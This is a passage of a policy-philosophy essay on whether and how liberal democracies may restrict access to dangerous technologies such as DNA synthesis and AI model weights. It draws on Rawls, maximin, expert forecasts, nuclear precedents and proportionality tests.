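The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that liberal democracies can survive with all their present liberties. John Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* quotes their argument that causing great harm is much easier than doing equal good, and that weapons are becoming ever more accessible to the few people who would use them. Bostrom makes a similar argument. Persson and Savulescu's book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) concludes that democracies may have to curtail privacy, and that researchers should look for drugs or genetic changes that would make people behave more morally.

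*The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement* denies that anyone has a moral right to privacy, which it defines as a right that other people not acquire true beliefs about you. It argues that you have no right that a stranger not look at you for a moment, and that you don't gain one just because he keeps looking. On this view, the law may still forbid stalking, because someone who follows another person for weeks is probably planning something. The paper similarly argues that owning a weapon is not wrong in itself, but that a state may restrict ownership because of the risk that owners will violate other people's rights.

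In the paper, Persson and Savulescu answer the philosopher Jan Christoph Bublitz, who objected that people do have such a right. One of his examples was a man who gawks at a woman lying naked and helpless in the street. They agree that this is wrong, but only because the man exploits a situation he could not have created without violating her rights. Bublitz also counts using private information without permission as a breach of privacy, while they count only acquiring it. They add that a morally perfect God would not violate anyone's rights by knowing everything.

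Even if Persson and Savulescu are right about the word, their argument does not give a government much freedom to watch people. No intelligence agency is morally perfect. Agencies collect information in order to use it, and by Persson and Savulescu's own account, prolonged watching is alarming because the watcher probably plans to act. That is a reason for laws against stalking, and also for strict legal limits on a state that records every laboratory purchase.

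Their most extreme example is the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts everyone's decisions and prevents only atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they reply to Harris that the machine would leave people extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies taking away the rest. A liberal could accept much of this, because the machine stops only people who are about to commit an atrocity. A republican would still object, because everyone would live at the mercy of whoever could reprogram it. Real access restrictions are far less precise than the machine, and even a very good screening test may turn away thousands of innocent people for each dangerous one.

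Vojin Rakić, quoted in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, replies that compulsory moral enhancement would improve our chance of survival by giving up a key element of human existence. This is a serious objection to altering people's minds by force, but it does not apply to requiring identification from people who buy DNA. Law & Liberty's review *Turn On, Tune In, Recycle* raises a more practical problem. Persson and Savulescu think ordinary voters are too short-sighted to make the necessary sacrifices, yet those same voters would have to approve the treatment. The review also describes their discussion of weapons of mass destruction as much thinner than their discussion of the environment.

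Some writers argue that catastrophic risk weakens the case for democracy itself. Lever's *Democracy, Privacy and Security* considers democracy as a resource for preventing attacks and catching attackers, as well as a constraint on the people who do this work. A laboratory technician who notices a colleague growing something strange is more likely to report it if she trusts the police to treat them both fairly. A government that spied on every laboratory might lose that trust, and with it warnings that surveillance could not replace.

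### Precaution and the worst case

A government that cannot estimate the danger may follow the precautionary principle, versions of which differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is reasonable, because a state could be certain about small-group catastrophes only after one had happened. A stronger version forbids a technology until its supporters prove it safe. DNA synthesisers could not meet that standard, because nobody could prove that no user will ever make a virus with one.

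The maximin rule puts the same cautious attitude into a form that can be calculated. It tells a decision-maker to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In this table, the payoffs are in arbitrary units:

| Option | Small groups can cause a catastrophe | Small groups cannot | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | −1,000 | 10 | −1,000 |
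| Restricted access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favours restricted access, since a worst case of 0 is better than one of −1,000. This holds even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, because probabilities play no part in the rule. Someone who weighed each payoff by its probability would restrict access only if that chance were above about 1%. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi made fun of this feature of maximin with the example of a New Yorker choosing between a dull job at home and a wonderful one in Chicago. Under maximin, the New Yorker would have to take the dull job, because the flight to Chicago might crash.

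Maximin has a more serious problem when restriction could also end in catastrophe. Suppose a third possibility is that the few officials who keep access to a powerful AI model use it to seize permanent control of the country, which open access would have prevented. In that case, open access has a payoff of 10 and restriction has a payoff of −1,000. Both options now have the same worst payoff, so maximin ranks them equally. Someone who judges the dictatorship to be slightly worse, at −1,001, would have to choose open access under the rule, but would have to choose restriction if they put it at −999.

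Probabilities would give better guidance here. If the attack has a 2% chance and the dictatorship 0.1%, the expected payoff is −1 for restricted access and about −10 for open access. If the probabilities are reversed, it is −20 for restricted access and about 9 for open access. The strong precautionary principle has the same problem as maximin. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that it forbids every option, since regulation creates dangers too.

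In a 2020 article called *Maximin*, Sunstein describes the rule as generally a terrible idea for regulators, but he finds it attractive in four situations:

- The worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely.
- It is unlikely, but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost on average.
- The probabilities have a "fat tail", so that extreme outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

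Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies acting when the worst outcome is likely enough or bad enough to be worth preventing on average. Maximin adds something only when the risk has a fat tail or nobody knows the probabilities. Even then, Sunstein urges caution about using it if preventing the worst outcome would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large benefits. He points out that a new technology may also have a small or unknown chance of producing a "miracle", which a regulator who looks only at disasters will ignore.

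The probability of a small-group catastrophe is close to unknown, so the harm done by the restriction itself matters most. Screening DNA orders takes a little of customers' time and money and gives nobody much new power, which makes it a good candidate for the rule. Permanently closing the best AI models to the public is a poor candidate because it could delay new medicines for years and would concentrate power among those who kept access.

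A short delay is easier to justify than a permanent ban. If a developer waits six months before releasing a model's weights, the public loses six months of benefits, but the developer can use the time to test whether the model helps novices make a virus. This testing needs to happen before release because nobody can recall the weights afterward. But officials who fear blame for a disaster can always find a reason to wait another six months, so a law that allows such a delay should make the delay expire unless officials produce new evidence of the danger.

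## Deciding when citizens dispute the danger

When officials present evidence for withholding a model's weights for another six months, some sensible people will study it and remain unconvinced, but the law will still bind them. Rawls thought a liberal state owes these people public justification, which means giving reasons for a coercive rule that all reasonable citizens could accept. Under his principle of legitimacy, officials use political power properly only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. A minister could publicly justify closing a laboratory by pointing to its leaking air filters, but not by citing scripture that forbids altering viruses, since citizens of other faiths could reject that premise.

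Reasonable citizens, in the sense used here, are willing to live with others on fair terms and accept that honest people will disagree. They need not be clever or well informed. Someone who wants to be free to release a plague therefore has no veto over restrictions, but a virologist who doubts that any amateur could make one deserves an answer.

### Evidence that everyone can assess

Rawls discussed evidence most fully in section 34 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), on religious toleration. *Liberty of conscience* (2015), a reference entry on Rawls, explains that for him a state may limit this liberty only if it can reasonably expect damage to public order otherwise. That expectation must rest on observation and reasoning that everyone can accept, including science where its methods are not controversial. Rawls added that the damage should be "reasonably certain or imminent", not merely possible.

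Rawls illustrated the rule with two kinds of intolerance. Thomas Aquinas argued that if the state may execute forgers, it may execute heretics, because corrupting the faith is worse than corrupting the coinage. Nobody can check that premise by ordinary means. Locke would not have tolerated atheists because he thought they could not be trusted to keep the bonds of civil society. He was wrong, and experience could show it. Rawls thought this difference mattered more than where each man drew the limits of toleration.

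The case for restricting a dangerous technology rests on some claims that people can check and some that they cannot. Any competent virologist can judge whether a laboratory could build a certain virus from ordered DNA, and researchers have tested whether a chatbot helps novices. But nobody can check how many people would use such help to kill millions. Bostrom argues that a few people in any large population would choose destruction. His argument resembles Rousseau's conjecture that people cannot live in peace with neighbours they believe to be damned. Rawls rejected that conjecture, replying that psychological arguments of this sort, however plausible, cannot justify intolerance without support from common experience. Aum Shinrikyo gives Bostrom's argument some of that support, but does not establish how many people would choose destruction.

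If governments had to meet the standard of section 34 in full, they could hardly ever act to prevent the first catastrophe caused by a small group, because it would seldom look certain or imminent until too late. They could not even ban a private warhead whose owner seemed harmless. But Rawls made the standard strict because he highly valued liberty of conscience, and keeping a warhead is nothing like practising a religion. He also confined the demands of public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, as *Public Reason Revisited* sets out. He expected reasonable people to differ over most economic and social laws. Often we can say only that such a law is not clearly unjust, and then it is enough that a legislature passed it properly under a just constitution.

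A rule about DNA orders can therefore rest on a danger that is neither certain nor imminent. A rule that cut people off from every capable AI model would come much closer to restricting basic liberties and would need evidence closer to what Rawls required for limiting religious freedom. In both cases the state should show its evidence to the people it restricts. Otherwise they have to take the danger on faith, as heretics had to with the danger Aquinas said they posed.

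### Whether forecasts can justify a restriction

Some advocates of restriction try to make up for missing evidence with expert forecasts. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject this use of forecasts of human extinction from AI. They argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a policymaker who acts on a probability has to be able to explain where it came from.

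They see only three ways to explain one to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. An astronomer can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid by counting thousands of small impacts and working out how frequency falls as size increases, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters disagree enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and people with strong records in forecasting spend months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 were:

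| Group | Low estimate (25th percentile) | Median | High estimate (75th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds. Trusting whoever has the best forecasting record does not help either, because success with ordinary events is almost no guide to success with rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who matches the first except that he never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that forecasts of AI's dangers are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to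 take up forecasting them.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They put the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions. Closing off open-weight models, for example, needs an especially good explanation in their view, because it asks particular people and companies to give up something valuable to reduce a speculative risk.

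This argument about the numbers is persuasive, but extinction by AI is harder to study than an attack by a small group. Much of the uncertainty about extinction concerns whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine, which does not exist, whereas researchers can already study terrorist groups, pathogens and DNA suppliers. For such an attack, the argument applies fully only to q, the yearly chance that a given user causes a catastrophe, which is as much a guess as any of the forecasts in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism would be fair to a legislator who voted for a restriction because "the experts say 3%", but not to one who voted for it because novices had made a virus in a test.

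They are also less cautious about their own forecast. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction, and a commenter on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Another argued against both sides that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single figure for the chance of doom does not show. If a restriction cannot reduce a 3% risk, that risk is no reason to impose it.

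Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent position depends less on doubts about forecasting. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want defences that go beyond aligning models and stopping their spread. The most neglected of these, in their view, is resilience, a society's ability to withstand an attack and recover. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

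Resilience is much easier to justify to a sceptic than a ban. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would save lives in an ordinary flu season, and nobody has to give up a tool to get them. But resilience is not always an option, for example against a nuclear bomb. And expecting dangerous models to stay widely available is a weak reason to allow it, because their availability depends partly on what governments allow.

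### The risk of leaving access open

Suppose a private laboratory keeps a pandemic virus next door to a woman who thinks an escape is likely, while the owner thinks it almost impossible. Whether the state closes the laboratory or does nothing, it imposes one person's estimate on the other. If it does nothing, the woman has to live with the owner's estimate without having agreed to it.

Open access, like a ban, is a legal arrangement that the state enforces and that some reasonable people reject. If the woman tried to break in and burn the samples, the police would stop her and a court would punish her. Because the state uses force to protect the laboratory, she can ask for a reason she could accept, just as the owner could if the state shut it. A defender of open access therefore can't distinguish the two cases by saying that only the ban involves coercion, which a state has to justify.

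The two complaints may still differ in weight. The owner's loss is certain and specific, while hers may never happen. But the state can reopen a laboratory and pay the owner for lost time, and it cannot undo an epidemic. Putting the whole burden of evidence on either side ignores one of these facts. It makes more sense to require more evidence for restrictions that are more burdensome and harder to reverse, and less when waiting could do permanent harm.

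Two sides can sometimes agree on a restriction without agreeing about the danger. Suppose one legislator puts the chance of an attack that kills a million people at 1% over ten years, and another puts it at 0.01%. If each life is worth $10 million, the first expects $100 billion of harm and the second $1 billion. Suppose also that either of two measures would remove the whole risk: screening DNA orders, which costs $500 million over the decade, or closing a popular AI model, which costs $20 billion. Both legislators should vote for the screening, although their estimates of the risk differ a hundredfold, but only the first should vote to close the model.

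*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends seeking this kind of agreement in AI policy. It uses the legal term "incompletely theorized agreement" for a deal in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such deals suit urgent practical problems when the underlying dispute can't be resolved soon. One of the paper's examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters had very different ideas of where rights come from. Similarly, one legislator could support DNA screening to stop terrorists and another to prevent accidents caused by careless customers.

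Such agreements can cover only measures that each side has its own reason to want. A person who sees no danger in open-weight models gains nothing from a ban on them. Supporters of such a measure can offer public evidence and argument, but someone eventually has to decide over the objections of reasonable people.

### Evidence the public cannot see

People who dispute a forecast can at least read it, but when the evidence is secret, they cannot tell whether they would find it convincing, and Rawls's condition fails however good the evidence is. Officials are also tempted to use secrecy to hide mistakes. Publishing the details of a dangerous experiment could help an attacker, while revealing that it was badly designed would only embarrass the agency, and outsiders cannot tell which of these an official is trying to avoid.

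Much of the evidence can be made public. The laboratory trials of AI models reported how many novices took part, what help they had and how many succeeded, without giving instructions a reader could follow. These are the facts citizens need to judge whether a model is dangerous. A government could publish the same facts about its own tests and withhold only the name of the pathogen and the steps that worked.

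When publishing even a summary of the evidence would be dangerous, people inclined to doubt the government should examine the evidence on the public's behalf. A committee of legislators from several parties could do this with scientists it chooses, and could publish its vote. Citizens would still have to rely on trust, but they would be trusting people with a motive to find mistakes. The law could also set a date for releasing the evidence, because a secret that would help an attacker today may be in textbooks in ten years. These measures do not provide public justification in Rawls's sense, so a restriction based on secret evidence should be narrower and expire sooner than one whose grounds everyone can read.

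Secret rules are harder to justify than secret evidence. An attacker learns little from the criteria for a licence, but an honest applicant who doesn't know them cannot tell how to comply or whether an official has broken them. The US government has not published its framework for access to frontier AI models, so the framework is open to this objection.

### What opinion polls can settle

Polls of Americans in 2026 found majorities in favour of caution about AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn't in the Room*, reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured pausing AI development and the construction of data centres so that safeguards could be put in place. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

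The wording of these questions matters a good deal. The question about a pause included a purpose that hardly anyone opposes, and the pause drew more support than federal regulation even though it is the more drastic step. Quinnipiac's 86% is more impressive because the question mentioned slower development as a drawback, but most people would barely notice that drawback. Someone who wants every model tested may still want everyone to be able to use the models that pass, and neither poll asked whether respondents would give up a model they used at work or whether strangers should have to.

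Majority support in a poll would not make a restriction on access legitimate, even if the question were perfectly worded. Respondents answer in seconds, usually without hearing the other side, and nobody can appeal to them or vote them out. A legislature that passes a law has to settle its details, defend it against opponents and face voters afterwards. However large the majority in a poll, a dissenter would still have no explanation of why the rule is fair to her.

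Polls can still refute a claim about what the public accepts. In a remark that Austin quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that it is worth accepting some harm from AI in exchange for its benefits and for leaving people free to choose. Some people accept that trade, but the polls are good evidence that most Americans have not agreed to it. A company that relied on their consent would be mistaken.

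### Democracy against guardianship

If the public knows little about viruses or AI, it can seem sensible to let experts decide. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this idea guardianship and traced it back to Plato. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he defended democracy against it in a case that is hard for democracy, because nuclear strategy is highly technical and a mistake could be irreversible.

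Dahl argued that governing well takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that technical training gives nobody special authority about morality. A physicist can calculate how many civilians a bomb would kill, but physics can't settle whether a country may threaten to kill them to prevent a war. Dahl accepted that democracies need experts, but people can rely on an expert and still keep the final say, as patients do when a surgeon recommends an operation.

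The same division applies to access restrictions. A virologist may be able to estimate how many novices could make a virus with a model's help. Her training does not equip her to judge how long a delay to new cancer drugs would be worth accepting to halve that number. She may also know no more than other citizens about facts outside her field, such as what a small company loses when it cannot use the model.

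But Dahl's argument shows only that experts have no special claim to decide what matters, not that voters will get the facts right. A voter with good values who believes that epidemics are a hoax will still choose badly.

Porter and Gibbons build on this weakness in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. They start from Rawls's original position, an imagined meeting at which people choose the principles of justice for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political liberty, including one vote each. Porter and Gibbons point out that the people at this meeting also do not know which generation they belong to, so they would want earlier generations to have protected them from existential catastrophe, because liberties are no use to the dead. Porter and Gibbons define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys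 humanity's ability to develop a sense of justice and live by its own ideas of a good life.

Democracies may be bad at preventing such catastrophes. One vote hardly ever changes a result, so few voters have a reason to study the issues or correct their prejudices. Politicians who want to be re-elected prefer benefits that voters will see soon. Porter and Gibbons conclude that people in the original position have a significant reason not to require democracy, and should allow societies to experiment with other liberal systems, such as giving better-informed citizens more power or choosing lawmakers by lot. They do not claim to know that any of these would work better, but they argue that democracy's flaws are so serious that, without evidence about the alternatives, we have no reason to assume they would be worse.

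Porter and Gibbons leave open whether other considerations, such as the self-respect that equal citizens enjoy, outweigh the reason they have found. They would also keep all of Rawls's other liberties, so their argument does not support an ordinary dictator.

One reply is that a large group can judge well even when its individual members do not. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters choose independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 49% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters are right even half the time on questions like these, or that they judge independently. They add that measures against existential risk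 are seldom on the ballot. The theorem neither answers their objections nor shows that majorities would judge badly, since nobody has measured how often voters are right about dangers that have never occurred.

### Why the experiment is a bad bet

Porter and Gibbons argue that people in the original position have a reason not to require democracy, because it may not always minimise existential risk. This argument is weaker than it looks, partly because the same is true of every political system and nearly every right. Freedom of movement, for example, helps an epidemic to spread, so people in the original position would have a reason not to require that either. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that their reasoning might count against other liberties as well. A reason that applies so widely does little to show that democracy in particular should be optional.

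The experiments would also be hard to learn from. Porter and Gibbons recognise that we can't wait for an existential catastrophe to see which system handles it best, so they suggest looking at how well systems deal with other complex, long-term problems. But a country that gave extra votes to scientists might manage its pensions well for thirty years and still fail to stop a terrorist with a virus.

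Ending the experiment could be harder still. In a democracy, people hurt by a bad policy can help to vote it out, but if the experiment takes away their votes, they have to rely on those who gained from it. Porter and Gibbons require political inequality to benefit everyone, including the people with less power, but someone has to enforce that requirement. They also count permanent and universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, so a political system that made an epidemic less likely but a permanent tyranny more likely might increase the existential risk it was meant to reduce.

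Guardianship would also require choosing who gets more power. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the median forecasting expert did. A country that gave authority to the AI experts would probably restrict far more than one that chose the forecasting experts, and both groups could fairly claim to be well informed. Citizens would have to decide between them, which would bring back the disagreement that guardianship was supposed to remove.

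Porter and Gibbons's argument is weaker for catastrophes caused by small groups than for extinction, since humanity could recover from most of them. Their criticisms of voters and politicians are still a good reason to improve democratic decisions. Rawls allowed constitutions to limit majorities through courts and special voting rules, and a legislature can appoint a body to test AI models while keeping the power to overrule it. Porter and Gibbons reply that no reform is likely to make democracy the best possible system for this purpose. That would matter only if someone had found a better system that people could safely leave.

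### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Democracies already live under something close to guardianship where nuclear weapons are concerned. One person, a president or prime minister, generally decides whether to launch them, with checks by at most a handful of officials. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (Van Buuren, 2025) examines whether this is unavoidable. The usual defence is that missiles may arrive within minutes and destroy the government before it can respond. Legislators would have no time to debate, and delaying the decision might leave it to military officers. The wish to keep the decision with an elected leader thus paradoxically leads to a process that excludes almost everybody else.

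But a quick decision matters only for retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is long enough to consult some legislators. Even retaliation can wait if enough weapons survive, and India plans on that basis. Much of the concentration of power therefore results from the strategy a country chooses.

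Deterrence also encourages deception. A leader who would never launch has to sound like one who would, so voters cannot tell which candidates would launch. Van Buuren concludes that countries could make nuclear policy much more democratic, but never democratic enough, because a nuclear war would be too fast and destructive for anyone to reverse the decision or hold the leader to account.

Rawls nevertheless thought that liberal peoples must keep some nuclear weapons as long as outlaw states threaten them, a view Doyle (2013) discusses in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*. Doyle objects that Rawls overlooked the effect on a country's constitution, since deterrence can require the country to give up the checks on power that it is trying to defend. Doyle draws on Deudney, who calls nuclear weapons intrinsically despotic but notes that leaders who control them still face elections, courts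 and legislatures in everything else.

The history of one-person control of nuclear weapons is a reason not to give one person control over access to viruses and AI. The excuse for the nuclear exception is that the decision has to be made in minutes, whereas a rule about who may buy DNA takes months to write and years to apply. An official may need to suspend an account quickly, but a court can review the suspension the following week. A licensing agency also doesn't have to bluff, since it loses nothing if applicants know exactly what it will do. Power given to a single office also tends to stay there. Eighty years after the first bomb, no nuclear-armed democracy has brought the decision to launch under anything like ordinary democratic control.

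### Companies that decide for everyone

Companies make many of the decisions about access to AI. Altman's remark defended looser safeguards than those of his competitor Anthropic, and Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers either, so the objection applies equally to a company that restricts its models more than the public would like.

Rawls's principle governs political power, which a company acting alone does not normally have. A small developer that refuses to discuss viruses owes its customers no more public justification than a bookshop owes for its choice of books, although Mills would limit even private guardrails. This changes when companies act together. Austin describes plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate the testing of models before release and the reporting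 of incidents. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Unlike that body, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, the AI body has no government overseer.

If every leading developer applied the same rule, it would affect the researchers they refused much as a law would, but no legislature would have passed it. The companies may well have more expertise than any agency, and shared testing is better than none. A statute could keep these advantages by letting the companies write the technical tests. It could also require them to publish their standards and give a public agency the power to change those standards and hear appeals.

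Government involvement does not help if it is arbitrary. In late September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to regulate themselves. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had attended the signing, revealed that his agency was investigating several of those companies. Austin thinks the administration remains free to approve cooperation it likes and threaten cooperation it dislikes. This gives companies a reason to set access rules that please officials, and makes it hard for voters to tell who decided on a rule. Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable, and this arrangement does badly on all three.

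### People abroad and the assessment of risk

Van Buuren also argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy because the people they would kill mostly live in other countries and have no vote on their use. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, most decisions about dangerous technology have the same fault. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If their government lets a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, it exposes the other 96% to the risk, and if it forbids publication, it denies them the benefits.

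Nobody could apply this principle literally, since almost every important law affects some foreigners and there is no fair world election. Giving each government a veto would not work either, because many governments do not represent their people and a single veto would preserve the status quo. A democracy can still take outsiders seriously by publishing its reasons, hearing evidence from foreign scientists and counting deaths abroad the same as deaths at home when it estimates harm. It should not treat foreigners' lack of a vote as an argument for either side, since they have no more say over open access than over a ban.

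The people who assess these risks are unrepresentative even of rich countries. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the then-dominant approach to studying human extinction as "techno-utopian", because it assumes that an enormous, technologically advanced future population would be extremely valuable and that people today have an overwhelming duty to bring it about. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted even the broader family of moral theories this view belongs to. Billionaires have provided much of the field's funding.

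These values can affect a risk estimate through the definitions it uses. Under an influential definition from Bostrom, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never reached technological maturity. Many people would call that a success. A regulator who used an estimate of "existential risk" without checking the definition could restrict people's freedom to prevent something they would not consider a danger.

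Cremer and Kemp want more varied researchers and methods, a clear separation between studying catastrophes and judging what makes the future valuable, and democratic deliberation about what to do. Like Porter and Gibbons, they think extinction is a very serious problem, but they conclude that it calls for more democracy. Their criticism weakens the case for restricting small groups less, because people don't need a theory about distant generations to see that killing a million people would be terrible, and whether a novice can make a virus doesn't depend on anyone's values. The criticism is most relevant when advocates justify a very burdensome restriction by counting trillions of people who might one day exist.

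Citizens can help decide what laboratory trial result would justify closing a model, though they cannot vote on the result itself. A government could choose a few hundred people by lot and pay them to spend several weeks questioning both worried and sceptical experts. This panel could then recommend a limit on risk before anyone knew which company's model would exceed it. Porter and Gibbons think such panels are among the more promising democratic reforms, because members hear from experts and have no election to win. But voters cannot remove unelected members, so the panel's recommendation should go to the legislature, which would have to accept it or explain publicly why not.

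## Choosing the mildest control that works

A legislature that accepts the danger still has to decide what to do about it. It could ban the technology, license it, check who buys it, or spend the money on vaccines instead. Courts in many countries judge such choices by proportionality, the test that a restriction must work, must be the mildest that works, and must not cost more than it protects. They usually take it in four steps:

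1. Aim: is the goal important enough to justify limiting people's freedom?
2. Suitability: would the restriction help to achieve it?
3. Necessity: would a milder measure work as well?
4. Balance: is the benefit worth what people lose?

A restriction has to pass every step. In 1986 Canada's Supreme Court struck down a law that presumed anyone caught with illegal drugs meant to sell them. Fighting the drug trade was an important goal, but the law failed on suitability because having a small amount of a drug does little to show that someone is a dealer.

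Preventing mass murder is obviously important enough, so the arguments about dangerous technology are mostly about the other steps. Necessity is hard to apply because milder measures usually work a little less well. Suppose screening DNA orders would prevent 90% of attacks, and closing most biology laboratories would prevent 95%. If a milder measure has to work exactly as well, screening doesn't count as an alternative, and officials may compare closing the laboratories with doing nothing. It is fairer to compare each measure with the next milder one, so that closing the laboratories would have to be justified by the extra 5% of attacks it would prevent.

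### The available controls

| Control | What innocent people lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Every use of the technology | Gives up all the benefits |
| Licence | Time and money, and sometimes access | Officials may refuse people unfairly |
| Customer screening | Some privacy, and access if the screen makes a mistake | Misses attackers with clean records |
| Supervised access | Privacy while they use the technology | The supervisor has to recognise misuse |
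| Staged release | Time, for those who get access last | Achieves little unless somebody uses the delay |
| Secrecy | Knowledge, and the chance to criticise | Other people can rediscover the secret |
| Liability | Money, through higher prices | No company can pay for a large enough catastrophe |
| Stronger defences | Money, through taxes | Some weapons have no good defence |

How strict a control is depends on how many people it affects and how much each of them loses, so these controls have no fixed order from mild to strict. A ban on private warheads takes almost nothing from ordinary people, while logging every question people ask a chatbot would take some privacy from millions.

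Liability is attractive because it leaves everyone free to act and makes careless companies pay. Anderljung and Hazell cite an American law that lets credit card holders dispute any fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. Liability works less well for catastrophes. If each life is worth $10 million, an attack that killed 10,000 people would bankrupt a DNA supplier worth $100 billion. The supplier's owners would lose no more if the attack killed a million, so they have too little reason to prevent the worst attacks.

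*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats prevention as only one part of protecting the United States from biological threats, alongside detecting an outbreak, tracing who caused it, responding and recovering. Stronger defences restrict nobody's access to technology, so if they would protect people as well as a restriction, the restriction fails the necessity step. But a country may need years to build defences such as vaccine factories, and a restriction can be necessary until they are ready. A law that restricts access for this reason should require a review as the defences improve.

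### From banning nuclear material to licensing it

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the US government could own fissionable material, which can fuel a bomb or a reactor. In 1954 Congress let companies own and run reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel. Ten years later Congress let licensed companies own the fuel as well.

Plutonium was just as dangerous in 1964 as in 1946. But by then companies wanted to use reactors to make electricity, so the ban prevented more useful work than before, and a licence with inspections could protect the material nearly as well. The law still bans private nuclear weapons, but it places few requirements on people whose radioactive material could hardly hurt anyone. For example, a typical household smoke detector contains a speck of radioactive americium, so its manufacturer needs a licence, but people can own one without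 a licence.

Congress could start with a ban because hardly anyone outside the government was using fissionable material, so few people had anything to lose. Banning a popular AI model would take away something millions of people already rely on. The nuclear history therefore supports starting strictly with new technologies more than it supports banning established ones. Starting strictly makes particular sense for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

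### The hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act also restricts information. Its "Restricted Data" category covers all data on the design and manufacture of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified. In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public and that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. The government asked a court to stop publication.

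An order that stops someone from publishing is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing its article. Judge Warren noted that the Pentagon Papers described past events and that publishing them risked little more than embarrassing the government. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, since no similar statute had applied to the newspapers. The physicist Hans Bethe told the court that the article described design ideas missing from the public literature.

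The order covered only the technical parts of the article, because Warren saw no reason why people needed those parts to debate nuclear policy. This resembles Scanlon's distinction between giving people reasons and giving them means. Warren feared that the article would help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and get the bomb sooner. He did not fear that a small group would use it, writing that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" because it takes a large industry and many skilled scientists.

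Warren based his decision on the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that nobody could undo a nuclear war, whereas a later court could correct a mistaken order against the magazine. His argument is a good reason for caution, but like the maximin rule, it does not account for how likely each outcome is. A court that relied on this argument alone could suppress almost any article about a terrible weapon.

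The order did not keep the secret for long. Other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in MTSU's reference work on the First Amendment. The order had a good aim but was barely suited to achieving it. If one determined writer could work out the design, so could others, and the court case gave them a reason to try.

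Controlling the scarce material is the main safeguard against the building of nuclear weapons, and secrecy adds little. Secrecy matters more if information is the only thing an attacker lacks, as it might be with a virus that anyone could make in a basic laboratory. But a single leak would then be enough to defeat secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists, which has many Nobel laureates among its members, warned the court that genetic engineering might one day produce such a case. It thought the two sides would do better to settle these conflicts outside court.

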